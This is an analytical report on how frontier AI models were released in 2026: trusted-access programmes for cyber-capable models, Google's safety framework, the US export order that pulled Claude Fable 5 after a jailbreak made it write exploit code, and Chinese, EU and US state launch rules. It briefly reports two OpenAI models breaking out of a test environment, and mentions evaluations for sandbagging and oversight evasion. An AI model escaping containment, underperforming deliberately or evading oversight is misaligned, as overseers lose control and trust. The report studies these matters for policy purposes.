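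In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Google announced Argon less than four months later. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic's lead over Google and OpenAI, counted from April, was therefore at most about six or seven months.

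Defenders' lead over criminals may last longer because both competitors also put safeguards on their models. That lead ends when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, sells access to one without checking how customers use it, or has the weights stolen. Each new developer of such models makes it more likely that one of these will happen.

### Argon's 13 days

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google would collect testers' feedback before making Argon widely available and was voluntarily giving the US government early access.

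Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. According to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, Fairwind members received a version without the guardrails that limit help with hacking. These guardrails hinder defenders, who often have to show that an attack would work before anyone will pay for the repair.

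Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). In the Gemini app, it went to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*). These subscribers could also use it in AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

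In 13 days, defenders could repair only a small part of what such a model finds. But Google designed the public version to refuse requests that could help with a cyberattack. Fairwind members therefore keep an advantage after the wider release, as long as Google keeps giving them the unrestricted version and attackers can't get around the refusals. Anthropic held back all of Mythos Preview, while Google held back mainly Argon's riskier abilities after 13 October. Google's approach gives ordinary customers a useful model much sooner but relies far more on the filters.

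Fairwind members used Argon without those filters, so the Fairwind period was not a good test of the filters. The members' experience could show how skilled the model was and how much it helped defenders. Evidence that the public version was safe had to come from other sources, mainly deliberate attempts to break it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates separately how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and weapons. The protections include safety training, checks while the model is answering, and monitoring of accounts after launch. Outside testers examined Argon's cyber abilities, knowledge of weapons and capacity for manipulation. Google also considered whether the model recognised some of the tests or deliberately did badly on them. All of these subjects are relevant to deciding whether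 to widen access.

The report dates from October, so the public had at most 12 days to question this evidence before subscribers got the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on the day of the wider release, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an update to Argon's card on the same date. Google may have used the testers' feedback to decide when to widen the release, but the dates are also consistent with a schedule fixed in September.

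### Critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles a model that might be this dangerous. Google defines each critical capability level by identifying the main ways a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, then determining the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. The framework has levels for cyberattacks, manipulation, speeding up AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

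A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. None covers cyberattacks, so the framework has no formal level for a model that helps many small-time criminals without making severe attacks more likely.

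Showing that a model has reached a given level of capability is much easier than ruling it out. A model that carries out a realistic attack in a test environment plainly has the ability, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time, and a determined attacker might get better results from it. Google tries to reduce this uncertainty by giving models extra software and computing power during tests.

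Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to warn staff if a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. For example, if the critical level were 80 on an invented 100-point scale and models usually gained 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be no higher than 65. A model that scored 70 wouldn't have shown the dangerous ability, but an improved version might. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google investigates further and plans its response.

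Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level. It adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the planned use. An internal body then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The framework sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

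Google may consider the size of a release, which matters for trusted access because a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. Google can skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers if it judges the residual risk acceptable. Skipping the assessment makes sense when the company knows each tester well, but it becomes harder to justify as the group grows.

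The other factor is which models people can already use. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 after others had released larger models. The reasoning is sound for a single launch, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can use an equally good one. But it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for all the others, since each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

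### Who benefits from a closed list

Trusted access gives the chosen organisations a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview to improve the security products they sell, while smaller competitors couldn't buy it. Large software companies could also use it to fix their products and then advertise them as safer.

Anthropic can reply that its launch partners' software runs on a very large share of the world's computers, so when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, it also protects customers outside Project Glasswing. A company with only a few dozen places to offer will therefore prevent more harm by starting with the makers of widely used software than by choosing participants at random. The donations and the June expansion also helped organisations that could not have paid or had no connection with Anthropic.

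The programme still leaves out most defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best cyber tools. After the June expansion, the programme had about 200 organisations, at most a thousandth of that number. Access may also depend on location. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, mythos.one's personal guide to the models, reports that as of September only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1. A water company in Portugal would then have to wait for its suppliers to find and repair the flaws, even though it may face the same attackers as one in Ohio.

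Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually run this kind of work. Such a body could choose participants without considering whether they are good customers, but it would need technical staff and would probably decide more slowly than a company.

### What outsiders can check

Critics suspected in 2019 that OpenAI had called GPT-2 dangerous to attract attention. The same suspicion applies to Mythos Preview, because claiming that a model outperforms nearly all human hackers is good advertising for a company that sells coding tools.

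Anthropic offered stronger evidence than OpenAI had. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux were in code that anyone can read, and its maintainers fixed them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash of the details and promised to release the details after a fix. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April.

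This method can't show how many of the thousands of flaws were serious, or whether a cheaper model that was already public could have found them. Independent researchers could test the second point by running older models on the unpatched versions of the same programs. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the case for restriction convincing on the day of the announcement. Examining the flaws is more useful than guessing at the company's motives, because a sincere warning can also be good marketing.

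### Leaks and use inside the company

Each new member adds employees and computers through which an attacker could reach the model. As an invented example, if each member had an independent 1% chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one intrusion that year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. This increase explains why new members must meet Anthropic's security requirements.

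The damage depends on what the intruder takes. A stolen password lets the intruder use the model until the company notices and closes the account. A stolen list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker even without the model. Theft of the weights is the worst case because the company could never undo it.

For a model at the cyber level, Google recommends security designed to withstand dishonest employees and well-resourced groups that don't work for a government. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might also want such a model, but recommends no stricter standard, partly because the cost would slow innovation and partly because defenders could use AI to adapt after a theft. Defenders would need enough time to do that, however. If thieves had taken Argon's weights in the first week of October, most defenders would not yet have had the model. Google adds that its actual security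 may often exceed its recommendation.

Trusted access also does not restrict the developer's own staff, who have the model first. Anthropic's employees had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew about it. Google's framework requires adequate safeguards against misuse before an external release but not before internal use. Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient protection against misuse by employees.

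The rules are stricter for models that could speed up AI research or escape human oversight. Google also reviews high-risk uses of these models inside the company. In Argon's safety report, Google concluded that the model was not significantly speeding up AI research from start to finish, although it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. The framework lets Google base such a conclusion partly on its own rate of progress, which is probably better evidence than a benchmark. But few outsiders can see that evidence, so most would have to trust Google's conclusion.

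Some internal risk is unavoidable, since staff can't test a model without running it. A company can reduce that risk by treating employees somewhat like Fairwind applicants, giving the unrestricted version only to those whose work requires it and recording what they do with it.

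## The US government's part in releasing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and Google themselves chose which organisations would get Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon first. But in June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to customers officials had approved. Both models were available to the public by 9 July.

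| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, and Commerce let some organisations use Mythos 5 again |
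| 30 June | Commerce lifted its restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public |

### What the executive order asks for

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

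The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access lasts, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

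The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not have created one anyway without a law from Congress. But the order leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Three days of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic presented Fable 5 as safe for general use because its filters blocked most requests related to hacking.

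According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, testers including the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those filters before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

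Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Accounts conflict about what happened next. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable 5 offline within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

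The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

### How an export rule stopped a product at home

US export law covers technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

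Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The restriction also applied to its own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to repair the filters.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but noted that export controls best fit a model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked it.

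Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign company could collect enough of a model's answers to train a similar one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules' provision on releases to foreigners in the United States exempts object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the original program from it with much effort. The essay also notes that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, whereas the letter also covered people such as a schoolteacher in Canada.

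One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials had reason to worry about Fable 5's filters. Anthropic had warned in April that criminals could misuse a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos Preview's successor, so anyone who could get past all the filters would have those hacking abilities.

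Administration officials said this had happened. According to Fox Business, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. The Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, contained no technical evidence. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

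Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company gave the same tasks to less capable models and found that many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work.

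Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little danger, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could do on other code. If the code Amazon used contained only simple flaws, even Mythos 5 with no filters would have found only simple ones. A better test would be to try the jailbreak on programs with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and see whether Fable 5 finds them.

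The Commerce Department's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were well placed to run such a test. Anthropic says they examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately summarizes their view, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a jailbreak had bypassed all the safeguards.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two measures by Anthropic's account and high on both by the officials' account. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which experiments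 to run before anyone withdrew the model, though the scale itself would not have settled who was right.

### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order is understandable because the two sides disagreed about the filters that Fable 5 relies on, whereas Mythos 5 relies mainly on careful selection of its users.

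Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a partial jailbreak would be more likely to unlock something harmless.

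Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Besides the classifier, Anthropic had promised the government wider early access to its future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

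If the classifier was decisive, the episode resembled an ordinary launch review held after the launch, in which reviewers found a fault, the company fixed it, and the product returned. If the promises mattered more, the government used a restriction on one product to obtain commitments about others.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by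 customer".

About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had known it might need to release the model in steps, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

OpenAI had judged the risk acceptable in its own review. It rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable version, Sol, found flaws and produced parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

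In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. But if Altman had been planning an open launch, the government's request explains the 20-company limit better than OpenAI's caution does. The government had no finished threshold of its own to apply because the classified test was not due until August.

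OpenAI hoped the preview would show whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. As with Argon, evidence about misuse had to come from deliberate attacks. OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single AI chip. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The limited release lasted 13 days.

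### Requests, orders and offers

| Model | What the company offered | What officials requested | What the government ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Testing before launch, and later wider access to future models | That Anthropic fix or withdraw Fable 5, by Sacks's account | A licence for any use by foreign nationals |
| GPT-5.6 | A month of previews | A first release limited to approved customers | Nothing |

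The administration says the GPT-5.6 process was voluntary. When a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Lutnick, by contrast, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported. Both statements can be legally accurate, because Fable 5 required a licence and GPT-5.6 did not.

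A request can still put pressure on a company if the company has just seen what may follow a refusal. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the framework is therefore "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic had to take down Fable 5. Neither of the June cases involved a company that declined such a request, launched anyway and faced no consequences, which would be the best evidence against the think tank's view.

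A formal licensing system would at least give companies a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable 5 decision the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access.

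Unwritten standards also make favouritism hard to detect. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a security risk after a dispute about military uses of AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export restrictions. That doesn't prove officials acted out of hostility, and their request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that they were worried about hacking in general. But they asked OpenAI, which had better relations in Washington, for a limited launch, while Anthropic lost a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could check whether the difference in risk justified the difference in treatment.

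The government had a case for acting before Congress wrote such a standard. Mayer Brown observed that Commerce had used its existing tools against what officials saw as a serious threat, and could still replace them with narrower rules. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If the officials' description of the jailbreak was right, waiting months for a new law would have left a powerful hacking tool available to everyone.

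### A finished framework that nobody can read

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August and then sued for them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the White House cyber office listed another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the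 withheld records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

Protect Democracy had asked for the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which AI companies join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The government has good reasons to keep the hacking test secret. If the test were public, developers could train a model to do well on it, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. Those reasons don't apply to the legal authority or basic matters such as how long a review may last and who makes the final decision.

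Because the framework's rules aren't public, it is hard to tell how officials have applied them to later models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to the government and vetted defenders, which resembles the sequence in the executive order, but outsiders can't check whether the release followed the framework.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a more important case because, unlike GPT-5.6, it had a Critical rating for cybersecurity. By the reasoning they used in June, officials would have had a stronger argument for limiting its release. Because the NSA's threshold is classified, the public can't tell from OpenAI's rating whether the government counts Astra as a covered model. The government could publish when it got access to each covered model, and any limits it requested, without revealing anything about the test.

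## Launch rules set by law in China, the European Union and US states

China, the European Union and three US states have published binding rules for companies that release generative AI. Only China's rules work much like prior approval, in which a company must wait for an official decision before it launches. Under the EU's rules for AI models and the state laws, the company decides whether to launch but may face penalties later if it broke the rules. The Trump administration calls its framework for early access to AI models voluntary and keeps the text secret.

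| Rules | What must happen before launch | Who checks | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, public generative AI services | The company assesses the service and files it | The company, then the internet regulator | The regulator |
| EU, most advanced models | The company assesses the risks and judges them acceptable | The company, usually with an outside evaluator | The company; the European Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model |
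| EU, high-risk applications (from December 2027) | The company shows that the product meets the legal requirements | The company or, for some products, an independent body | That body, where one is involved; national authorities can act after launch |
| California, New York and Illinois | The company publishes a safety framework (in Illinois from 2028) | The company; in Illinois, also a yearly outside auditor from 2028 | The company |

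### Filing a service in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any public chatbot probably can, the company must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. A company whose product only calls an already filed model registers with the local internet regulator instead. The invented health chatbot runs on another company's model, so in China it could take this lighter route. Companies must also file the algorithm separately with the national regulator, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe as "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

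By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the latest notice from the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so companies filed almost 500 more in ten months. Each product must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, so users can check it against the official list.

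Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but it involves much more than submitting a form. Officials in Beijing give applicants one-to-one guidance and had cut the average time to two months by February 2026 (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). That is still a substantial delay when competing models are often only a few months apart.

### How to pass the Chinese test

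The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that supports these filings, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include privacy breaches, copyright infringement, harm to physical or mental health, and badly inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

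The company builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least once a month and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in both samples |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 checked by people | At least 95% refused |
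| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 checked by people | At most 5% refused |

The content bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The standard itself requires the 90% mark, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

Suppose a chatbot passes the content test by giving acceptable answers to 920 of the 1,000 questions in each sample. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), which is enough to pass that test. But it fails because it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), which is too many. Google's tests of Gemini's image generator apparently didn't check for excessive refusals, and the app ended up refusing harmless requests.

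The bank of questions that a model should answer includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. The chatbot has to answer many of them in a way that officials accept, which gives the state more influence over what the chatbot tells people than a list of banned topics would.

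A model can also pass on its average score while failing completely on one subject. If the content bank has 2,000 questions, with 50 on each of four particular risks, a random half will contain about 25 on each. A model could fail all 100 of these, get everything else right and still score 90%. The refusal test is stricter. With 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 contains about 12 on each risk, and the model may wrongly answer at most 15 of the 300. It could therefore fail completely on one risk and still pass, but not on two.

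The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so it is less lenient than it sounds for a public service. The company can then add filters, including a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords that it updates every week. The test questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users should see far fewer of them.

The list of 31 risks doesn't specifically include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the main concerns of Western frontier safety frameworks, although one risk covers content that endangers national security. The list doesn't include flattery either. A company must repeat its own assessment after an important update, but a model as flattering as the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 might well pass, unless testers wrote questions about harm to mental health that exposed the problem.

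It is hard to tell how closely companies follow the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published an English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the official lists. Some of those products may have broken content rules rather than skipped the filing, but the figure suggests that regulators also need to police much of the market after launch.

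### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and applications. The strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

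Once a company knows it is developing such a model, it must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. Most companies follow a Code of Practice that explains how. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

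Under that chapter, which appears in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company should provide a safety framework at least two weeks before launch. The framework defines measurable tiers for each main risk, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. The company therefore has to decide in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model.

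The company then tests the model and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or withhold the release. Gradual release can be one of these safeguards. The Code's examples include giving access to vetted users first and widening it as monitoring results come in. But the Code, like NIST's guide, lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

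In a Model Report, the company must justify its decision to launch, say what would invalidate that justification, and include the relevant test results with at least five random examples from each evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show regulators only the model's best behaviour.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but doesn't have to read or approve it before then. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report, including most of the test results, up to 15 business days after the launch. It must still promptly send a shorter report with its reasons for going ahead.

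The Code requires companies to use outside evaluators for part of the check, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company can't appoint anyone suitably qualified. The second exception could become common if skilled evaluators are scarce. After launch, the company must also give outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies. It normally can't delay the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

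Companies that follow the Code must report a serious incident within 2 days if a model contributes to a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors poorly may learn of an incident late and still meet the deadline.

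### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

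The European Commission (2026) says "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its powers if those fail. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

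OpenAI, one of those companies, had already given the EU reason to doubt that regulators would hear of problems early. In July, it confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

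The Commission also has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The EU's later dates for high-risk applications

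The AI Act's rules for applications depend on what a product is for, not on how advanced its technology is. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan as examples of high-risk uses. An ordinary writing assistant could run on one of the world's most powerful models without being high risk.

The EU postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law that postponed them also introduced the ban on "nudification" tools.

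Before selling a high-risk system, a company will have to show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone uses, the company will check this itself. Some products, including many medical devices, will need a certificate from an independent body, which is a form of prior approval in the EU. The invented health chatbot might need one if it counted as a medical device, even though its underlying model could launch without anyone's permission.

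National authorities will enforce most of these rules, but many governments have been slow to prepare. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Three state laws and no approval requirement

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most powerful models, and most of their duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None requires a company to get approval before launching a model.

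California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new model by the time it is released. It also protects employees who report dangers. A company that breaks its published framework can be fined. However, each company chooses what to commit to in its framework, and strict commitments expose it to more legal risk than vague ones.

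New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires companies to publish frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, as The Paypers noted in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A short deadline helps officials warn others while an incident is still under way, but the first report will often be incomplete.

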